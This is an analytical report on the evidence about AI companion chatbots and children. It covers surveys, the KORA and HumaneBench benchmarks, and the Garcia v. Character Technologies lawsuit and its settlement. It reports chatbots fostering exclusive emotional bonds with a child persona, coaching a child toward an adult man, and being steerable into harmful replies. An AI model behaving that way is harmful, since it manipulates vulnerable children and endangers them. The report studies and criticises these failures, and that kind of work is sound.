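Young people describe uses of AI that could help them. In the March survey, 40% of children who use AI had practiced conversations or social skills with it, and the share was higher among lonely children. Of those who had discussed their feelings with AI, 39% said a chatbot had told them where to find mental health support, and the figure was 48% among the lonelier ones. McKenzie Craig, a 17-year-old in Massachusetts, told NPR that a chatbot helps her put her tasks in order when she feels overwhelmed.

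The surveys don't measure improvement, so a child who rehearses a difficult conversation with a chatbot and then has it with a friend looks the same in the data as one who only rehearses. The surveys also can't rule out benefits, because a lonely child who uses a chatbot might have been lonelier without it. Correlations that suggest harm deserve as much caution as those that suggest benefit.

#### Why the rate of harm is still unknown

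Zhao's and Fang's teams did not design their trials to study adolescents, whose friendships and self-control are still developing. Teenagers might be more vulnerable than adults, as Stein argues, but an adult sample can't show by how much. Researchers would struggle to justify assigning a distressed 14-year-old to a companion app. They could more easily ask teenagers who already use one to stop for a while, as Zhao and colleagues did with ChatGPT users.

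Stein collected cases in which something had gone wrong, so they aren't a representative sample of heavy users. Even a representative sample would include many people who were already isolated, which would make it hard to tell whether heavy use had caused their problems.

Individual cases can show that a product behaved dangerously, as the chat logs in the Raine case do, but they can't show how often chatbots cause harm. When most teenagers use chatbots, some who die by suicide will have used one whether or not it played any part. To measure chatbots' effect, researchers would need to compare users with similarly distressed teenagers who didn't use them.

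Trials of this size are also too small to detect rare but severe harm. Suppose a chatbot caused a severe crisis in one user in 10,000. A trial with 981 participants would have less than a one in ten chance of including such a case, yet the same rate among millions of teenagers would mean hundreds of crises. Researchers cannot tell from a reassuring average or a handful of terrible cases whether chatbots cause such crises.

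### What Humane Evals and KORA measure

CHT has responded to this shortage of evidence with Humane Evals, the program that Khan and Moore discussed with Raskin in August 2026. It aims to bring researchers, psychologists and engineers together to build ways of measuring how AI affects people. The episode's notes describe an effort to create expertise and infrastructure, not a finished test with scores.

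Center for Humane Technology's *What We Do* says the organization's psychosocial evaluations are meant to find out how AI products affect people in practice and to shape "the public's understanding of these harms". These aims can conflict, because an organization that already calls the effects harms has reason to expect to find harm. It would therefore need to publish its methods and any results that go against its campaigns.

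KORA, the benchmark Collin founded, already scores models on their replies, but it doesn't measure what happens to children afterwards. According to KORA's documentation, it covers 25 risks and three age groups from 7 to 17. Software outlines risky situations and expands them into detailed scenarios. An AI playing a child then holds a three-turn conversation with the model, and an AI judge grades the model's behavior as failing, adequate or exemplary.

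Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety*, which covers the first half of 2026, found that models failed in nearly half of the scenarios on average. Anthropic's models had a median score of 75%, OpenAI's 55% and Mistral's 13%, and OpenAI's best and worst models were 53 points apart. GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2, so newer models weren't always safer. Companies have since released more models, so the ranking is out of date.

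Models scored especially low in the areas closest to the podcast's concerns, with 27% for parasocial attachment (a one-sided bond with a character or public figure) and 28% for handling mental health. They scored even lower on academic dishonesty, at 16%.

The team also repeated each test after telling the model the child's age. Every model improved, by 26 points on average, and Herlin concludes that models can already behave differently with children. That conclusion is less convincing for emotional safety, where the gain was only 14 points. The published breakdown is also hard to reconcile with the average, because the largest gain in any area is 27 points and three of the five gains are 21 or less.

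Avoiding human-like behavior accounted for only about 1% of the variation in models' overall safety scores (R² = 0.01), while how often a model suggested involving a parent, teacher or other trusted adult accounted for 77%. This is awkward for CHT, because it suggests that making a chatbot sound less human would not, by itself, make it safe for children. It doesn't refute the case against anthropomorphic design, though. The overall score includes topics such as cheating on homework, where a warm tone makes little difference, and three turns are too few for attachment to form.

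#### Testing the apps

A model's answers may change once a company builds an app around it, so KORA also tested 11 popular apps. In *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*, 47% of 1,144 conversations failed, and no app earned an A. Seven of the apps coached a child on getting closer to a man in his twenties. Apps built for school did better than companion apps and general assistants.

In KORA's test, Character.AI promised a lonely 10-year-old persona a secret bond and said it would never leave, which is the kind of exclusivity Carlton described. The company barred minors from open-ended chat in November 2025, according to Robb's slides, and KORA appears to have run its test after that. KORA used the apps in their default mode and set up a child's account only where sign-up required it. The reply may therefore show that a child could get past the age restriction, rather than what the company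 offers users it knows are children.

Across the apps, resisting flattery predicted safety better than any other behavior, which supports the podcast's concern about sycophancy. Pointing a child to a trusted adult predicted safety less strongly for apps than for models. Neither finding is very firm, because there were only 11 apps. KORA's method page also shows that each app had only four conversations per risk, so one different reply would change an app's result on that risk by 25 points.

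Another test gives a somewhat different picture. Rumage (2025) reported that most chatbots tested on HumaneBench, a benchmark from a separate organization called Building Humane Technology, were safe by default but easy to steer into harmful replies. HumaneBench measures whether models protect human well-being in general, whereas KORA tests them with children. Academic groups have also started to build tests specific to children. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) uses a grading scheme based on developmental psychology for ages 7 to 11, and *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models recognize risks before they become explicit harm.

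#### A safe reply and a good outcome

KORA reports the limits of its app tests. An AI plays the child and may not talk as real children do, the conversations are short, and a low score indicates a risk but doesn't prove that any child was harmed.

High scores also need caution, because a model can do well by telling a child to speak to a trusted adult, and that advice helps only if the child has one and follows it. Gault reports that in Gallup's data, lacking a trusted adult outside the family was strongly associated with having no friendships, online or in person. The children most likely to rely on a chatbot may therefore be the least able to use this advice.

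To learn whether the advice works, researchers would have to follow the children and check, for example, whether a month later they had spoken to anyone, were sleeping better or were using the app less. Herlin asks AI companies to share anonymized usage data, which would help show how distress and reliance develop over time but would leave out most of what happens after a child closes the app.

### The show's corrections

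In the Humane Evals episode, Raskin said that Sewell Setzer died in 2025, which the Center for Humane Technology (CHT) corrected to 2024 in the episode notes. This was a careless mistake about a case CHT had worked on, but it was easy to correct.

In the KORA episode, Collin said that half of parents had never talked to their children about AI. CHT corrected this to four in ten, based on what it calls the best study on the topic, which it doesn't name. That is close to the result of Common Sense Media's March survey, in which 44% of children, and 41% of those who use AI, said no parent had talked to them about using AI safely. The survey figures rely on children's recollections, and parents might answer differently. Compared with those figures, Collin's "half" was six to nine points too high, which hardly affects her argument.

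CHT also corrects mistakes that made its opponents look worse. After the October 2026 episode on transhumanism, it acknowledged that Harris had wrongly described the writer Daniel Faggella as an accelerationist, when he has argued for slowing AI down. The show seems fairly reliable on checkable names, dates and figures. Its claims about what chatbots do to children are harder to correct, because the studies that could confirm or refute them are mostly still to come.

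## Can a chatbot maker be held liable for a defective product?

A plaintiff has to show only that a particular product injured a particular person, not how often chatbots harm teenagers. Garcia's lawyers relied mainly on product liability law, which holds makers and sellers responsible for injuries caused by defective products. Jain told the podcast in November 2024 that she thought their case was the first to use product liability together with consumer protection law against an AI product. A federal judge let most of the case go ahead in May 2025. The parties then settled, so no jury considered whether Character.AI was defective or whether it caused Sewell Setzer's death.

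### The theory

In the Center for Humane Technology episode of 7 November 2024, Carlton argued that an AI app is a product shaped by its maker's design choices, so a company that releases one without safety features should be responsible for the consequences. Jain added that the harm was foreseeable, which matters because a company's duty of care depends on what a reasonable person would have expected. She said researchers had described these dangers before the founders left Google, but their company still offered the app to children as young as 12.

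Jain gave two versions of the case against Google. In the first, Google quietly approved of the founders leaving to build the app. In the second, Google knew the risks and still supplied cloud computing and processors, which she valued at tens of millions of dollars or more. Harris preferred the first version. He described a Silicon Valley habit of letting startups take risks that a large company can't, then buying them back. Nobody on the episode offered direct evidence that Google had planned this, and the second version is easier to prove.

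The lawyers also expected a defense based on Section 230, the US law that shields online services from most liability for content supplied by others. Carlton said the law was less relevant because Character.AI's own model had written the messages. This seems right, because Section 230 doesn't protect a company from claims over content it helped create.

Jain said Section 230 gives companies full immunity. The Center for Humane Technology corrected this in its episode notes, saying that Congress had later made exceptions for crimes such as sex trafficking and for intellectual property theft. The correction is slightly wrong. Congress added the sex-trafficking exception in 2018, but the original 1996 law already excluded federal criminal law and intellectual property.

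### What the judge decided

The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), signed by Judge Anne Conway on 20 May, ruled on the defendants' requests to dismiss the case. At this stage a judge must assume the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decide only whether they could plausibly make the defendants liable. Letting a claim proceed is therefore not a finding of fault. Conway noted that later evidence might disprove the allegation that Google had access to Sewell's data.

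| Claim | Main objection | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | The app is a service | Allowed for defects in the app, but not for ideas expressed in it |
| Negligence | The defendants owed Sewell no duty | Allowed, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that they could control |
| Negligence through breach of a Florida law on simulated sex shown online to under-16s | The chats were not simulated sex | Allowed, because neither side argued the point in detail |
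| Failure to warn | Garcia had not shown that she monitored her son's technology or read warnings | Allowed, because no precedent requires this |
| Deceptive and unfair trade practices | The alleged deception did not harm Sewell | Allowed, because the complaint says he believed the characters were real |
| Unjust enrichment | Sewell got premium features in return | Allowed, because it was too early to judge whether that was a fair exchange |
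| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | The conduct was not outrageous or aimed at Garcia | Dismissed, with no chance to amend |

The wrongful death claim also survived. Garcia voluntarily dropped Google's parent company, Alphabet. The two founders stayed in the case, but Conway allowed them to argue again after 90 days that a Florida court had no authority over them.

Some of the claims only narrowly survived. Jain had said on the podcast that sexual abuse laws were written with images or video in mind, not really chatbots, but that her team had based a claim on one anyway. Conway let that claim proceed without deciding whether written role-play counts. The deception claim relied on Sewell's alleged belief that the characters were real. The plaintiffs never alleged in the complaint that he thought the "therapist" was licensed, so one of the most striking findings from their tests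 gave this claim little support.

A trial would also have had to address whether the app caused Sewell's death. According to the complaint, a therapist had diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder without knowing about the app, and had blamed social media. The defendants could have cited the diagnosis as another explanation for his death, but Garcia's lawyers say the app caused the decline that led his parents to seek help.

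#### Defects and ideas

Florida's courts had no ready definition of a product that covered software. The legal guidance they follow gives examples such as a car, a water heater and a chair. US courts generally refuse to treat ideas or words as products, and one had rejected a mother's claim that a video game inspired the person who stabbed her son. But a Florida court had treated the Lyft app as a product after a ride-hailing driver, allegedly distracted by it, hit someone. The claim in that case concerned how the app worked rather than any idea in it.

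Conway found that Garcia's case included complaints about both content (the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide) and design. The design complaints were that Character.AI lacked age checks and tools for reporting problems, gave its characters human mannerisms and did not let users block indecent material. Conway held that Character.AI was a product insofar as the claims arose from design defects like these.

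This line is clear for age checks but much less clear for human mannerisms. According to the complaint, these include typing "Uhm" and insisting on being a real person, which are words as well as design choices. Conway reasoned that the alleged defects had made the harmful conversations possible, but every chatbot reply depends on some design choice. If a later court adopted this reasoning without a limit, very little would remain on the protected side of the line.

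#### Google's part

Conway accepted that Google could be liable as a component maker because, according to the complaint, it had contributed technology and the app couldn't have run without Google's processors. Publishing similar research would not have been enough to make it liable. She also allowed the claim that Google had aided and abetted Character.AI. That claim requires actual knowledge of wrongdoing, and the complaint cited internal Google research on the dangers of LaMDA, the founders' earlier chatbot model.

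That falls some way short of proof, because Google could have known that a model was risky in its own laboratory without knowing that another company was selling a defective app. Google said it had not known of any wrongdoing or substantially helped with it. Still, the ruling meant that Jain's second version of the case could go to trial, and it is probably a warning to cloud providers that tailor their services to one customer.

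### Is chatbot output free speech?

The defendants' broadest argument was that the US First Amendment, which protects free speech, ruled out every claim. Courthouse News reports that Character.AI cited earlier cases in which families blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game Dungeons & Dragons. The company also argued that a win for Garcia would violate the public's right to receive speech. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, from the Washington think tank AEI, says a "mountain" of precedent supports the first of these arguments.

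Conway agreed that Character.AI could defend its users' rights, much as a beer seller had once been allowed to challenge a law on behalf of young men who wanted to buy beer. But the company still had to show that its model's output was speech. It had compared chatbots to video games and social media, and Conway wanted to know how they were alike. Games communicate ideas through plot and dialogue that people have written. The defendants, she wrote, had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. At that stage, she was "not prepared to hold" that they are, so the company could try again with more evidence.

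Jain had anticipated this opening six months earlier, when she told Harris that the Supreme Court's 2024 decision on social media laws in Texas and Florida had left room for a different answer where AI generates the content. Conway relied on a passage in that case where Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human has made an expressive choice when a company hands a decision to a language model. But Barrett wrote it in a separate opinion that does not bind other courts, and she was discussing content moderation rather than conversation.

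In July 2025, Jain returned to the podcast with Larry Lessig of Harvard Law School. They were concerned that judges would largely set the limits on AI unless legislators acted. Lessig had argued in a 2021 essay, *The First Amendment Does Not Protect Replicants*, that the Constitution should not protect a machine's output if the machine is so sophisticated that its words can no longer be traced to a person's intentions. On this view, legislatures could regulate chatbots without meeting the strict tests that apply to laws on human speech.

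The main difficulty for Lessig's view is that people may have a right to read what a chatbot writes, even if nobody meant it. Conway's order quotes Justice Antonin Scalia's remark that the First Amendment is written in terms of "speech," not speakers. In June 2025 Character.AI asked for an immediate appeal on the question of users' rights, warning that the ruling could affect millions of Americans' access to information, according to MLex's *Character Technologies seeks appeal on question of users' rights* (2025). The free-speech group FIRE supported the request. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) calls AI a pervasive tool for communication and creating knowledge, and its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* describes Conway's analysis as "cursory".

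FIRE is right that a government that could freely censor chatbot output could stop people from asking about abortion or a war. But not every injury claim is censorship, and requiring an age check before a sexual role-play is very different from banning a political answer.

Each side also made claims that seem to conflict. The plaintiffs' side said that the output was the company's own, to avoid Section 230, and that it wasn't anyone's speech, to avoid the First Amendment. These positions are compatible if a chatbot's reply is something a company makes without meaning anything by it. Character.AI presented users as the creators of many characters while claiming constitutional protection for what its model wrote.

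### The settlement and the bankruptcy

The parties told the court on 7 January 2026 that they had settled. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the agreement included Character.AI, both founders and Google, and that they had also settled four other cases. AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026) places the suits in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas and quotes the filing's description of a "mediated settlement in principle" that still had to be finalized. Conway dismissed Garcia's case on that basis. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) says the parties had 90 days to complete the deal or show good cause to reopen the case.

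The court filing on the settlement is from January 2026, though some later coverage, including *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026), dates the settlement to 2025. The settlement was still pending in late February, when an Orlando law firm was fighting for a share of the fees, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*.

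Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, under rules that let a company keep operating while it sells itself or reorganizes. Reuters' *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, to sell some assets to Disney* (2026) reports that Disney had offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive license to some of the company's intellectual property. This was an opening bid that others could beat. The court approved the bidding rules on 4 November, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Character.AI expected to complete the sale of all its assets by late November or early December, and said the service would shut down if nobody bought it.

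It would be a mistake to treat the bankruptcy as a court victory for the plaintiffs. The company's announcement, which Dupré quotes, mentions "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* says that the company blamed high development costs. Lawsuits presumably made it harder to raise money, but the company had also lost its founders and dozens of other employees to Google in 2024. (Shazeer now works at OpenAI, according to Dupré.)

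### OpenAI, the states and Meta

Conway was interpreting Florida law, so her order doesn't bind the California state court where Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI defends itself there partly by arguing that Adam breached its terms of use. That may not be enough, because California generally expects manufacturers to guard against foreseeable misuse. OpenAI's own systems had flagged Adam's messages for self-harm, so it would be difficult for the company to argue that it couldn't have foreseen users talking to ChatGPT about suicide. Proving that ChatGPT caused his death is a separate issue and probably a harder one.

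States have also sued chatbot makers. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and other states followed on 14 October. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) sued Character.AI and its founders the day after the company's settlement with the families was filed, alleging unfair, deceptive and dangerous practices. Pennsylvania has also sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbots posed as doctors. An attorney general can usually bring a consumer protection case without proving that a product caused a particular death, which is the weakest part of the families' cases.

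Harris's model was the litigation against tobacco companies, in which state lawsuits eventually forced an industry-wide settlement. He complained in 2024 that major legal action on social media had taken 15 years. The Straits Times' *US teenager drops suit against Meta in social media addiction case* (2026) mentions a $375 million damages ruling against Meta in New Mexico, and NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that the company also agreed to sweeping changes to Instagram and Facebook.

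The social media cases helped Garcia directly, since Conway cited an earlier ruling that treated some features of those platforms like physical products. But those cases have tended to end in settlements. A second test trial in Los Angeles ended during jury selection, when Meta settled on 30 October 2026 (Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*) and Snap settled the following Monday (Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*). Settlements can change products and compensate families sooner than appeals would, but they create little new law for later judges to follow.

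### What the plaintiffs wanted and what they got

Jain said in November 2024 that Garcia's first aim was to warn parents around the world. Garcia has also pursued this aim outside court, including through her Senate testimony and a foundation that ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* describes as raising awareness of the dangers of chatbots. The case reached a large audience, but Common Sense Media's March 2026 survey suggests that many parents still haven't talked to their children about using AI safely.

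A second aim was to make companies install proper safeguards before launching a product. No court ordered this in Garcia's case. Character.AI added some safeguards anyway, but KORA later tested the app and still got a worrying reply.

Jain wanted a moratorium on AI chatbots for everyone under 18, and said that some of Character.AI's competitors already excluded them. In the biggest practical change, Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end "open-ended" chats for under-18s by 25 November and introduce age checks (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Matthew Bergman, one of the families' lawyers, said that he had not seen a company take responsibility like this in 30 years of litigation (Bloomberg Government, *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*).

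This came close to what Jain had asked for, but only one company did it. Kentucky's complaint alleges that the limit was not a complete ban. Kathleen Farley of Chamber of Progress, a tech industry group, compared the company's age checks to the way the film and video-game industries regulate themselves. Self-regulation has its appeal, but a new owner could drop a voluntary rule.

Jain's most ambitious demand was disgorgement, a remedy that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has used in recent years to make companies give up what they gained from improperly obtained data. She wasn't sure what it should mean for Character.AI, but it could have meant destroying the model, removing its training data or retraining it. The case settled before any court had to choose, and the bankruptcy then put the company's technology up for sale. Delaware and other states filed a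 notice in the bankruptcy case raising safety and privacy concerns and asking for protections for children, according to State of Delaware News' *AG Jennings seeks consumer protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* (2026).

Finally, Jain hoped to get past two legal obstacles, Section 230 and the First Amendment. Conway's order never mentions Section 230, so Carlton's argument went untested in this case. On the First Amendment, the plaintiffs got a provisional ruling from one trial judge. In its own case study, the Center for Humane Technology says the lawsuit "paved the way" for courts to consider AI a product. That is fair if it means other lawyers can cite the order, although no other judge has to follow it. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, predicted that the order would encourage more lawsuits and that early wins like this might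 be false hope.

### Writing liability into law

Carlton argued for legislation because product liability law differs from state to state, so the same death might have led to a different result elsewhere. Harris promoted CHT's own proposal for a federal liability framework, which is meant to give developers a reason to make their products safe. Carlton also wanted laws based on general principles, so that legislators wouldn't need a new one for each technology. Such laws are vaguer, however, and a company may not learn what a general duty requires until someone sues.

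The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would do much of what CHT wants. It would define AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defective ones. Courts would no longer have to decide whether an app is a product or a service. Critics of this kind of liability fear that it would overwhelm developers. The post on Goldman's blog raises the possibility that plaintiffs' lawyers could "extinguish the AI industry". That seems exaggerated given how few of these cases have reached a jury, though small developers would struggle with legal costs long before any verdict.

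California imposed specific duties through its companion chatbot law, SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies must disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. They must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue.

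These rules address some of what Jain's team found, particularly the absence of any message directing Sewell to help. They do much less about attachment, because a character could give its reminder and then go back to pleading with a child not to leave. The extra duties toward minors also depend on whether a company knows a user's age, which could discourage it from asking. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill in October 2025, saying it might in effect ban minors from using these products altogether. Jain had called for such a ban.

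Neither kind of law can settle whether chatbot output is protected speech. If the Supreme Court rules that it is, Congress could still classify the software as a product, but courts would have to decide whether the First Amendment allows any liability for what the chatbot says.
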